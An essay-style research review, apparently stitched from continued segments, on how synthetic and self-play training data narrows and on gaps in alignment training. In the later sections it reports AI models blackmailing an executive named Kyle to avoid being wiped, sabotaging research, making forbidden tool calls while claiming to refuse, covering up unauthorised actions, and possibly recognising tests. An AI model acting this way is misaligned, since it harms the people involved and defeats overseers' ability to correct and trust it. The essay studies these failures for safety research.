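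Whether these losses build up depends on how strongly a model's training scenarios affect the scenarios it later writes. If the effect is weak, each new base model largely resets the process, and the gaps stay about the same size across generations. But Hamilton and Mimno's study of the lighthouse keeper Elias suggests that even a small part of the data can have a strong effect. Starting each round from a pretrained model also doesn't guarantee a reset, since Shumailov and colleagues did so and still saw a decline.

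A model trained on answers from several models may inherit fewer of any one model's habits. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* using Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and human-written answers. They trained two Llama 3.1 models on the human answers, on answers from a single Llama model, or on answers from four different models. They then measured the perplexity of the trained models' answers, which is roughly how many equally likely words the original Llama would have been choosing between at each step. Higher perplexity means the trained model has moved further from the original's typical output.

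For the smaller model, the figure was 1.30 before training. It fell to 1.26 after training on one model's answers, but rose to 1.38 after training on several sources and to 2.68 after training on human answers. Both models also predicted human-written answers better after training on several sources than they did after training on one. Using several sources helped, but by the first measure it recovered only a small part of the difference between model-written and human data. This fits the finding in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models often give similar replies.

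More varied data does not necessarily make a model safer. Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning on either human or synthetic answers could remove a model's safeguards against harmful requests. The models trained on synthetic answers tended to write better replies, which potentially made their harmful answers more useful for misuse.

The experiment covers a single round and varies only the responses, because every model trained on the same human-collected questions. None of the studies described here measures how an assistant's scenarios change from one generation to the next. A developer that still has its older models could give each one the same constitution and prompts, then have people sort the scenarios into kinds. Newer models also differ in their pretraining, so a stricter test would train copies of one base model on scenarios from different generations and compare the scenarios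 the copies write. If the shared account became rarer with each generation of training data, the gaps would be passing from model to model.

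## When a model sets its own tasks

In the recipes described so far, the generator writes scenarios on request, and no training step rewards it for writing one kind instead of another. Some newer methods add such a reward. One copy of a model writes tasks, another attempts them, and the results determine which kinds of task the first copy will write more often. Researchers call this self-play, after the programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. It often ends in curriculum collapse, in which the model settles on a few kinds of task. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked.

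### A reward for borderline problems

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, began with two copies of the same base model, a proposer and a solver. Their prompt asks the proposer for a new competition maths problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

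r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − |C|/B).

The term 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| equals 1 when exactly half the answers agree and 0 when they all do, so it favours problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The last term penalises repetition. A program sorts the B problems in a batch into groups with similar wording, and |C| is the size of the group that contains this problem.

After a few training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers agree. The next round starts with the improved solver. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on seven maths tests from 42.6% to 49.1%, without any human-written problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model for both roles and has it set programming tasks, so running the code gives the right answer. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or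 zero if the solver never succeeds.

Under the R-Zero formula, the proposer can get a higher reward by repeating a template that works than by writing an original problem. Suppose it has found a type of problem that reliably splits the solver's answers in half, and ten problems in a batch of 128 use it in nearly the same words. Each loses 10/128, or 0.08, for repetition and scores 0.92. An original problem on which eight of the solver's ten answers agree scores only 0.39. The template would have to fill about 60% of the batch before its reward fell that low. If the proposer varies the wording enough, the program no longer groups the problems together, and the penalty almost disappears. The penalty also counts only repetition within a batch, so the proposer can reuse problems from earlier batches without losing any reward.

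A new type of problem is riskier for the model to propose than one built on a familiar template, because the solver may find it trivial. Training by reward makes outputs that earn above-average reward more probable, so the model uses the template more often.

R-Zero's gains did not last. The 4B model's scores dropped sharply in the fourth round, and the 0.6B model's peaked after the first. Wrong answers explain part of the decline. When GPT-4o checked samples of the majority answers, 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third. But Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause, because in a separate check by Gemini, the 0.6B model had begun to decline when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4B model was still improving when 49% of its were. They suggest that a loss of diversity may matter more.

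### How the problems narrow

The vocabulary-dropout study by Dineen and colleagues followed the R-Zero loop for five rounds with Qwen3 models of two sizes. Most of the collapse came between the first and second rounds. For the 8B model, the average difficulty of the problems jumped from 0.71 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Vendi score levelled off. Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, stayed flat throughout, and the novelty rate did too, even though it compares meanings. By the last round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's problems were suitably difficult for training the solver. The solver finished with an average of 39.4% on six maths tests, barely above the 38.9% it scored before training.

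Measures of wording can improve while the problems get worse. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) counted distinct pairs of adjacent words in R-Zero's problems. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the problems had become extremely long.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch a "diversity illusion" and divide it into two parts. The local illusion arises because R-Zero compares problems only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat problems from earlier rounds. The surface illusion arises because problems with different wording can need the same reasoning, such as a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles. As training went on, R-Zero's repetition penalty fell while both kinds of repetition rose. When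 GPT-4o compared new problems with the three most similar earlier ones, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

The proposed remedy lowers the proposer's reward when a problem resembles any single earlier problem, and also when it resembles the whole collection on average. To compare reasoning instead of wording, another model first turns each problem into a short program that solves it, with variables replacing details such as chickens and rabbits. The solver also gets some old problems mixed in with the new ones, so that it doesn't forget them.

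With these changes, the 4B model kept improving for five rounds and reached an average of 52.6% on the maths tests. Under R-Zero, its average had fallen back to 42.9% by then, almost exactly where it started. Removing the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. Although the changes slowed the repetition, GPT-4o still judged 53% of the final problems to be duplicates.

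Dineen and colleagues tried a blunter approach. For each batch, their program picks 15% or 25% of the vocabulary at random and gives those words a probability of zero. A template that relies on the blocked words becomes unavailable, and because the blocked words change with every batch, the proposer can't settle on a fixed set of substitutes. The solver's average scores after five rounds were:

| Words the proposer could use | 4B solver | 8B solver |
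|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Full vocabulary | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The heavier restriction helped the larger model most and hurt the smaller one, perhaps because a larger model can phrase the same thing in more ways. The 8B gain of 4.4 points is uncertain because the biggest contribution came from one competition test, on which the unrestricted loop's score had a standard error of 7.7 points.

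A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers took the problems the 8B proposers wrote in the last round, kept only those whose answers GPT-5 mini had independently reproduced, and trained a fresh 4B model on them. It averaged 41.3% when trained on the dropout problems and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary ones, so the more varied problems were better training data.

Variety did not make the answers more accurate. In every version of the loop, the share of problems the proposer answered correctly fell to between 32% and 39% by the last round. The solver's answers disagree on both hard and badly posed problems, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

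### Rewarding the rare kinds

Blocking words at random pushes the proposer away from its habits without pushing it towards anything in particular. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gave it a direction. The method, called Prism, divides mathematics into 128 clusters of problems with similar meanings and pays a bonus for problems from clusters that the proposer has seldom visited. If p is the share of the solver's answers that agree and c is the problem's cluster, the reward is

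r = g(p) × (1 + λ exp(−n_c / n̄)).

Here n_c is a running count of problems from cluster c, weighted toward recent ones, n̄ is the average count over all clusters, and λ is 5. The factor g(p) equals 1 when p is 0.75, declines on either side, and is zero below 0.5 or above 0.9.

For a problem of ideal difficulty, the reward is 6 in a cluster the proposer has never visited, about 2.8 in a cluster with an average count, and close to 1 in a cluster with ten times that count. Because the formula multiplies difficulty by rarity, a problem far too easy or too hard gets no reward, however unusual it is. The counts carry over from round to round, unlike R-Zero's penalty.

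In Mishra's comparison, the untrained model's problems fell into 89 of the 128 clusters. R-Zero reduced this to 65, while Prism raised it to 107. More than a third of R-Zero's problems belonged to a single cluster, and most problems in that cluster involved finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Prism also scored higher than five other self-play methods on six of seven maths tests.

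When Mishra tested the rarity bonus alone, it had a modest effect on the solver, raising its score on a 500-problem test from 79.6% to 80.5%, or about four more problems. Adding a second change, which restarts the proposer from the latest solver in every round, raised the score to 81.0%. These results depended on the size of the bonus, which is set by λ. With λ at 1 or 8, the full method did worse than R-Zero.

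Mishra built the clusters from the training portion of MATH, a collection of human-written competition problems, and acknowledges that they can't represent types of problem outside it. If the clusters had been built from the untrained model's own problems, the 39 that those problems missed would not have been included, and no bonus could have rewarded the proposer for reaching them. Prism shows that a reward can make a model cover neglected areas once someone has supplied a list of areas, but not that a model can discover what its own list lacks.

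### Documents and examples from outside

Other methods bring in outside material directly. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The passage supplies a subject that the proposer might not have chosen and an answer that doesn't depend on a vote. Qwen3 4B averaged 43.9% on tests of maths and general reasoning with documents, and 40.7% without them.

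The choice of documents strongly affected what the model learned:

| Documents (*SPICE*, Qwen3 4B) | Maths average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| General reasoning only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Maths only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

A model that trained only on questions about maths documents gained 13 points in maths but 2 in general reasoning. Adding general documents made up most of the difference in general reasoning but reduced the maths gain by about 3 points. The proposer bases its questions on the documents it is given, so topics missing from those documents are likely to be missing from the training questions too.

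Yu and colleagues used much less outside material. Their method, R-Few, gives the proposer zero to five human-made examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a pool containing 1% or 5% of a 232,000-example set, and the solver trains on some of them too. With the 5% pool, an 8B model averaged 56.7% on nine tests, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero and 56.0% for a model trained on the full set. A 4B model did better than R-Zero but scored well below the model trained on the full set. The length and variety of the questions stayed stable.

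The benefits again depended on the examples. When the researchers drew all the examples from one field, the model usually improved most in that field, with some spillover between related ones such as physics and maths. They see this as an advantage because it lets a developer steer the process, while Mishra sees it as a bias towards the topics that people happened to include. Both views are fair, because a developer who knows that a field is missing can easily add it with a handful of examples, but those examples do little for a field that nobody thought of.

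Outside examples can also add variety to open-ended requests, which are closer to alignment scenarios than maths problems are. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 requests with and without the 175 seed tasks from Wang and colleagues' *Self-Instruct*. The diversity of GPT-5.5's requests, measured by Vendi score, rose from 11.1 without seeds to 29.1 with the most effective way of using them. But every method also made the requests more similar to the seeds.

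Without seeds, different models produced markedly different sets of requests. This is more encouraging than the finding in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar replies, because it suggests that several proposers might cover a wider range of requests than one. They could still all omit the same kinds of request.

### From maths problems to ethical scenarios

Self-play has already spread beyond tasks with checkable answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have the proposer write a request and a short hint for answering it. The model being trained first answers without the hint. The proposer's reward is based on how much less probable that answer becomes once the hint is in the prompt. If a_t is the t-th word in an answer of length T, q is the request and h is the hint, the main part of the reward is

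δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(a_t | q, earlier words) − log π(a_t | q, h, earlier words)].

The model then trains to prefer answers written with the hint to answers written without it. On a test of chat quality, this raised a Llama model's score from 24.1% to 27.9% over two rounds, while a Qwen model's score fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. R-Zero's maths problems had lowered both models' chat scores, so training on open-ended requests avoided most of that decline.

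People set much of the range of subjects in advance. The proposer's prompt lists eight kinds of task, including writing, advice, coding and questions about ethics, and limits maths to about one request in six. An accompanying proof guarantees improvement only if the proposer's requests already cover a wide enough range, which is in doubt.

A large δ also shows that a hint changed the answer, but not that it improved it. Suppose a model would normally tell the wife about the surprise party. The hints "suggest that she ask her husband" and "say that Saturday is free" could both make that answer much less probable. If the proposer wrote the second, the model could learn to prefer the lie. A filter that discards the half of the examples with the largest δ would remove some bad hints, but it doesn't test whether a hint is bad.

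R-Zero's vote would have a similar problem. Suppose a proposer puts the husband's request in the system instructions, followed by the wife's question, and a judge model sorts the solver's ten replies by what they do. If five suggest asking the husband and five say that Saturday is free, the scenario earns the highest reward, as it should. If six say that Saturday is free, the lie becomes the "correct" answer and the solver trains to repeat it. If all ten say so, the scenario earns nothing and the filter drops it. The loop would discard situations where the model always misbehaves in the same way, because the filter can't distinguish them from tasks the solver has mastered. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that R-Zero's reward captures only how confused the solver is. Using several different solvers, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) does, would help only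 if they didn't all make the same mistake.

In mathematics, researchers could measure how often the vote was wrong by having a stronger model solve the problems. An ethical scenario has no answer key, so a judge has to check the answers, and judges are easily misled. Yu, Mou and colleagues gave nine models 150 pairs of replies chosen to test whether length, formatting or a confident tone would sway them. The models preferred the better reply between 36% and 54% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. With a written scoring guide, this rose to between 64% and 84%. A constitution might help a judge in a similar way, although it is far more general than a scoring guide.

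Ethical scenarios need to be realistic in a way that maths problems don't. Solving a strange problem about polynomials may still teach a model something useful, because the problem is still valid, but a strange ethical scenario may teach it very little about the situations people bring to it. Rewarding the proposer when the solver's replies disagree could make this worse. A contrived choice between one patient and five might split the replies every time, and the proposer could repeat it with different hospitals.

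Novelty is also harder to establish. *R-Diverse* compares problems by turning each one into a program, and Li and colleagues warn that this may not extend to subjects that are difficult to formalize. No program would show that a shared family account and a shared business account raise the same question about confidentiality, or that a third case with nearly identical wording raises a different one. Prism's clusters don't need programs, but they need a broad collection of starting problems, and ethics has no equivalent of an archive of competition problems.

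Some of the findings should still carry over, because they depend on the rewards, not the subject. A repetition penalty that covers only one batch can't prevent repetition across rounds, and a bonus for neglected areas works only for areas that have been mapped.

None of these studies had a proposer write scenarios for alignment training, so it is only an inference that such a loop would collapse within a round or two, or that more varied scenarios would make a model behave better. Most of the experiments used base models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may take longer to decline. In *R-Zero*, the decline started later in larger models but occurred at every size tested.

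There is some evidence that self-play can affect safety even when the tasks are unrelated to it. *ANCHOR* (2026) added feedback from an outside model to the self-play loops from *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* and found that this reduced the models' drift away from safe behaviour. The study examines how models behave after training on maths and code, not which scenarios they write.

The recipes that Kutasov and colleagues published don't train the generator on its results, so curriculum collapse doesn't apply to them directly. It would apply if a developer began rewarding a generator for scenarios in which the model misbehaves. That would be a natural way to look for failures, but at first the highest rewards would go to new versions of known failures, such as another scenario in which the model can blackmail an executive.

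## What a model does in situations its training left out

The blackmail tests give the clearest evidence of what a model does in a gap. In one test, the model manages a company's e-mail and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the e-mails that the company is about to have a man named Kyle wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reached that choice by reasoning. One model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because it could no longer serve its goal once wiped.

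Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded something like it, or the behaviour might have spread from training for skills such as coding. The third explanation, which they now largely accept, is that training almost entirely on chat left the model without practice in situations like this one. The model would then have relied on expectations from pretraining, its initial training on predicting text. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction about AIs that turn on people, and an inbox full of secrets resembles the start of such a story.

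Part of the evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". The training seems to have taught the model how a character called Claude behaves, so under another name it relied more on its general expectations of AIs. This matters because businesses that build products on Claude can give their assistants any name. But the model also misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

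Changing those expectations changed the behaviour. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, and then on ordinary chat. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than a copy given only the chat training, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that older stories caused the blackmail, since good examples might reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause.

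The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues report that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had no extra documents or stories. If the training had been teaching blackmail, more of it should have increased the misbehaviour. However, these runs used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they are weak evidence about training for skills. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions that improved a model's behaviour on every chat test of alignment except the one for blackmail. Skills training may therefore have contributed to the misbehaviour.

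### Copies of the test and advice to users

Anthropic first tried to fill the gap directly, by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations built from scenarios that Claude had written to be much like the tests. A judge model had already removed any conversation in which the assistant took the unethical option. Across three honeypot evaluations (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

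The researchers also tried selecting conversations with the preference model from Anthropic's regular training, but this worked even less well. They think this model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such a setting. A gap in the scenarios can thus also make the preference model less reliable at judging conversations.

Better replies made a much larger difference. To generate them, the researchers gave the model system instructions to reason carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and oppose deception, then removed these instructions before training. In the new replies, the model discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas in many of the old ones it had ignored the chance to misbehave.

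| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with better-reasoned replies | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row matters most for coverage. The advice data contained no tools and no dilemmas faced by the AI itself, yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. When a model trained on advice took the Kyle test, it considered five options, including blackmail, and accepted the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it.

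On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour than these tests, the model trained on advice also did better overall than either model trained on near-copies. Something similar seems to have happened in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Released models differ in many ways, so the experimental comparison is the better evidence. Both comparisons suggest that training on a test can make a model pass it without fixing much of the underlying problem.

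These results count heavily against the strongest worry about model-written data, that training on it does not prepare a model for situations the generator failed to imagine. Claude wrote the advice scenarios, and what the model learned from them carried over to a setting that none of them contained.

How far it carried over is less clear. *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes between widening the types of decision in training and widening the contexts in which those decisions occur. The advice data and the tests have very different contexts, but the decision is much the same. In both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, the user in the advice data and the AI in the tests. The wife who asks about Saturday presents a different decision. The model has to work out what it owes to each of two people, and nobody is tempted to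 break a rule for the sake of a goal, so training on advice about oversight may help less.

People had also found the gap before Claude wrote any of the advice. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents ten failures to fix that people had already identified. The agents' best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models, and they beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks could already measure all ten failures. Known failures may soon be easy to repair, which makes it more important to find the undiscovered ones.

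Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests and related tests, but Kutasov and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out the existence of scenarios" in which Claude would take harmful action that their tests miss.

### From chat to tools

Other studies have found the same gap between talking and acting that Claude 4 showed. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared identical prompts with and without tools. Prompts that the model always refused in plain chat led to substantially more violations when it had tools. In some cases, the model wrote that it was declining and made the forbidden tool call anyway.

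*Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models use tools to carry out some harmful requests that they refuse in text. It suggests that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes inside a model, so training one doesn't fully carry over to the other. Instructions that stressed safety made models refuse more in text, but in one comparison of six models, these instructions didn't significantly change how safe the tool calls were. If the explanation is right, developers have to train tool use separately.

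*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment methods developed on plain chat models are unlikely to carry over fully to agents. It cites an experiment in which standard training from human feedback fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

The advice data contained only chat, yet training on it nearly eliminated misbehaviour in tests that used tools, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. One possible reason is that much chat training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in words, whereas advice about a dilemma teaches reasons that apply equally to sending a message and calling a tool. The tests also measure different things, since *Mind the GAP* looked at harmful requests from users, while the honeypots give the model a goal of its own to protect. It would be useful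 to know whether training on the advice data also stops a model from using tools to carry out requests that it refuses in text.

Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that part of the gap was superficial. They began with reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with little or no system instruction. They then added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system instructions, some of which tried to describe a situation where helping would be acceptable. They kept the users' messages the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. Models trained on a mix that included these altered tasks improved faster on the honeypot evaluations. The gain was small but significant.

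The altered tasks contained no new ethical problem, so the improvement must have come from the changes to the tools and system instructions. The experiment changed both together, so it can't show which mattered. Perhaps a model that has practised good behaviour only in chats without tools treats a list of tools as a sign that different expectations apply. Whatever the cause, a developer could add the same variety to existing scenarios without thinking of any new ones. This would give the model access to the couple's calendar, but the developer would still have to think of the husband's secret.

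### Changing what the model falls back on

If a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on expectations from pretraining, a developer can try to improve those expectations instead of listing more situations. Kutasov and colleagues did this by training base models on constitution documents and fictional stories, and then on generic chats. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had much less assistant training than Sonnet 4, so they started from a higher rate.

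A larger set of over 300 million tokens reduced the rate of misbehaviour from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3 when the researchers added about 12,000 stories in which the AI showed what they call good "mental health", such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

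A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different sets of documents. Those that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about it and resorted to blackmail less often. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models, like Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". This, like the test with other names, suggests that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has learned about.

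Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such expectations from the beginning of training. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then described situations to each version and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other.

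| What the model read (Tice and colleagues) | Bad choices, matching documents | Bad choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row is encouraging because the relative improvement was just as large on questions that no document matched. The improvement also lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, a stage often called midtraining, gave most of the benefit.

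The second set of questions was fairly similar to the first, though. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets from published material on AI safety, and both offered two choices per question. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had almost no preference. A model that picks the better of two written options may still fail to produce it when the options aren't listed.

The model that had read about well-behaved AIs unexpectedly behaved slightly worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and seeking power, and the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic content. Safety training that covers one kind of problem may not preserve good behaviour on another.

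OpenAI's researchers then tested whether the approach works on a more capable model in more realistic settings. They trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs. They trained a second copy on the documents about badly behaved AIs and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason, without any safety training.

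On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On chat tests, the two copies that had read documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy that had read none. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. On tests with tools, the three copies were indistinguishable on average. Overall, the behavior of the AIs in the documents made less difference on tests that were less similar to the documents.

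The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, whatever the AIs in them do. They also say the documents might make models better at recognizing when they are being tested, in which case a model could score as safer without behaving more safely outside tests. This possibility is a serious objection to much of the evidence here. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so the models couldn't have known those scenarios, but they might still have recognized the type of test.

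OpenAI's team thought 340 million tokens might have been too few. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's sets of documents were about the same size and had a large effect on blackmail. The content is a more likely reason, since OpenAI used stories and reports about what AIs did in particular scenarios, while most of Anthropic's documents discussed the principles Claude should follow. OpenAI also left out the later alignment training that might have built on its documents.

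Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models first on documents that explained a specification and then on single-turn conversations that followed it. In e-mail tests like the one with Kyle, Qwen2.5 32B's rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5%, and Qwen3 32B's from 54% to 7%. Training on conversations with written reasoning but no documents lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough such conversations, Qwen3 did as well without the documents, so the documents may matter less to a developer with plenty of training data.

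In a small experiment in the same study, Li and colleagues trained two models on identical conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One model was first trained on documents saying that these preferences came from valuing affordable things, and the other on documents saying that they came from valuing American things. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fitted either value, and the documents determined which one the model applied to new subjects.

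Reasons also made rules harder to misuse. Qwen2.5 models that had learned five bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding many detailed subrules reduced it to 12%. This supports Askell and colleagues' argument for giving reasons in Claude's constitution, since a list of subrules has coverage gaps of its own. However, Li and colleagues had written the specification for their main experiment to deal with self-preservation and the protection of goals. Like the advice data, that experiment shows that training can carry over to new settings once a developer knows what kind of failure to address.

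### When the nearest training data takes over

A model in an unfamiliar situation can fall back on the rest of its post-training as well as its pretraining, and some of that post-training may resemble the new situation in ways that don't matter. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied this problem in Tülu 3, whose makers have released all its training data. Developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can learn to produce a chunk's behaviour whenever a prompt looks like that chunk, even when the behaviour is inappropriate.

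One part of Tülu 3's training data has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to correct users' mistakes. In around 250 of them, the user asks about an invention credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the right reply is that he didn't. The trained model also rejected true claims phrased the same way. If a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it could reply that he didn't.

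The chunk showed what to do when the claim was false, but the training had too few examples of the same question with a true claim. This small coverage gap led the model to reject some true claims. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of the 250 examples, or with added questions about real inventions, it rejected fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

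Other parts of Tülu 3's training data had stranger effects. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one set of programming exercises, and the model sometimes responded to formal language with unwanted code. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts trained the model to say that the research institute Ai2 had made it, but that was enough for it to sometimes credit Ai2 with other companies' models.

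Irrelevant cues can also make a model do worse on tasks it is able to do. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2 7B, barely changed.

An automated search found many mistakes of the same kind in leading companies' models. In one example, a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model treated this as an amusing riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic trained with the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, and it never blackmailed anyone in the tests. This mistake is much less serious than blackmail, but it shows that a model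 can reason well about an elaborate dilemma and still misread an ordinary message.

Murray and colleagues could trace causes only in Tülu 3, because the other companies don't publish their data. The researchers studied single messages and mostly imitation training. Preliminary results suggest that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen such habits.

The two accounts predict different mistakes with the couple. If the model falls back on pretraining, it may lie, because in most stories about surprise parties a friend who knows the secret makes something up. If it follows the nearest training data, it may read out the calendar entry for the party, because "Anything on this Saturday?" looks like thousands of requests to check a calendar. A developer could test this by renaming the assistant, which should change the answer more if pretraining is responsible, and by rewording the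 question to sound less like a calendar request, which should change it more if the nearest training data is responsible.

Anthropic's more recent experience gives some reason for caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, so it carries less weight than a controlled experiment, but it comes from the company that had, about seven months earlier, reported the success with advice. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Gaps in training may not have caused those incidents, but the incidents show that good results on the blackmail tests were not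 enough to establish how models behave elsewhere.

The advice data and Lindsey's assessment are compatible if how well training carries over depends on the kind of gap. Training seems to carry over well when a new situation requires reasoning that the model has practised, even if the setting is quite different. It is less reliable when the new situation looks familiar but requires a different response. The version with the emptied savings account may therefore be safer than the one with the party, because a wife asking where the money went is more likely to make the model consider honesty than a question about Saturday is.

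## How gaps are found

A developer can test a model on the surprise party only after someone thinks of it or some procedure turns it up.

Before there were chatbots, researchers worked on a version of this problem by looking for "unknown unknowns", inputs that a classifier labels wrongly but with high confidence. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) recounts that in 2015 Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into something like a game for people and found that the errors followed patterns. Later researchers wrote programs to search for groups of errors, one of which favoured finds spread widely across the data.

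Lippmann and colleagues tested whether a language model could take over the human part. They trained small classifiers on three tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and had a program change words or letters in the test sentences until a classifier made a confident mistake. In one example, changing "sad" to "dejected" made a classifier label a miserable message as positive. Crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 then proposed a possible cause for such mistakes, suggested another weakness the classifier might have, and wrote new training examples to match it. Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 19.5% on average, compared with 16.8% for the crowdworkers' examples.

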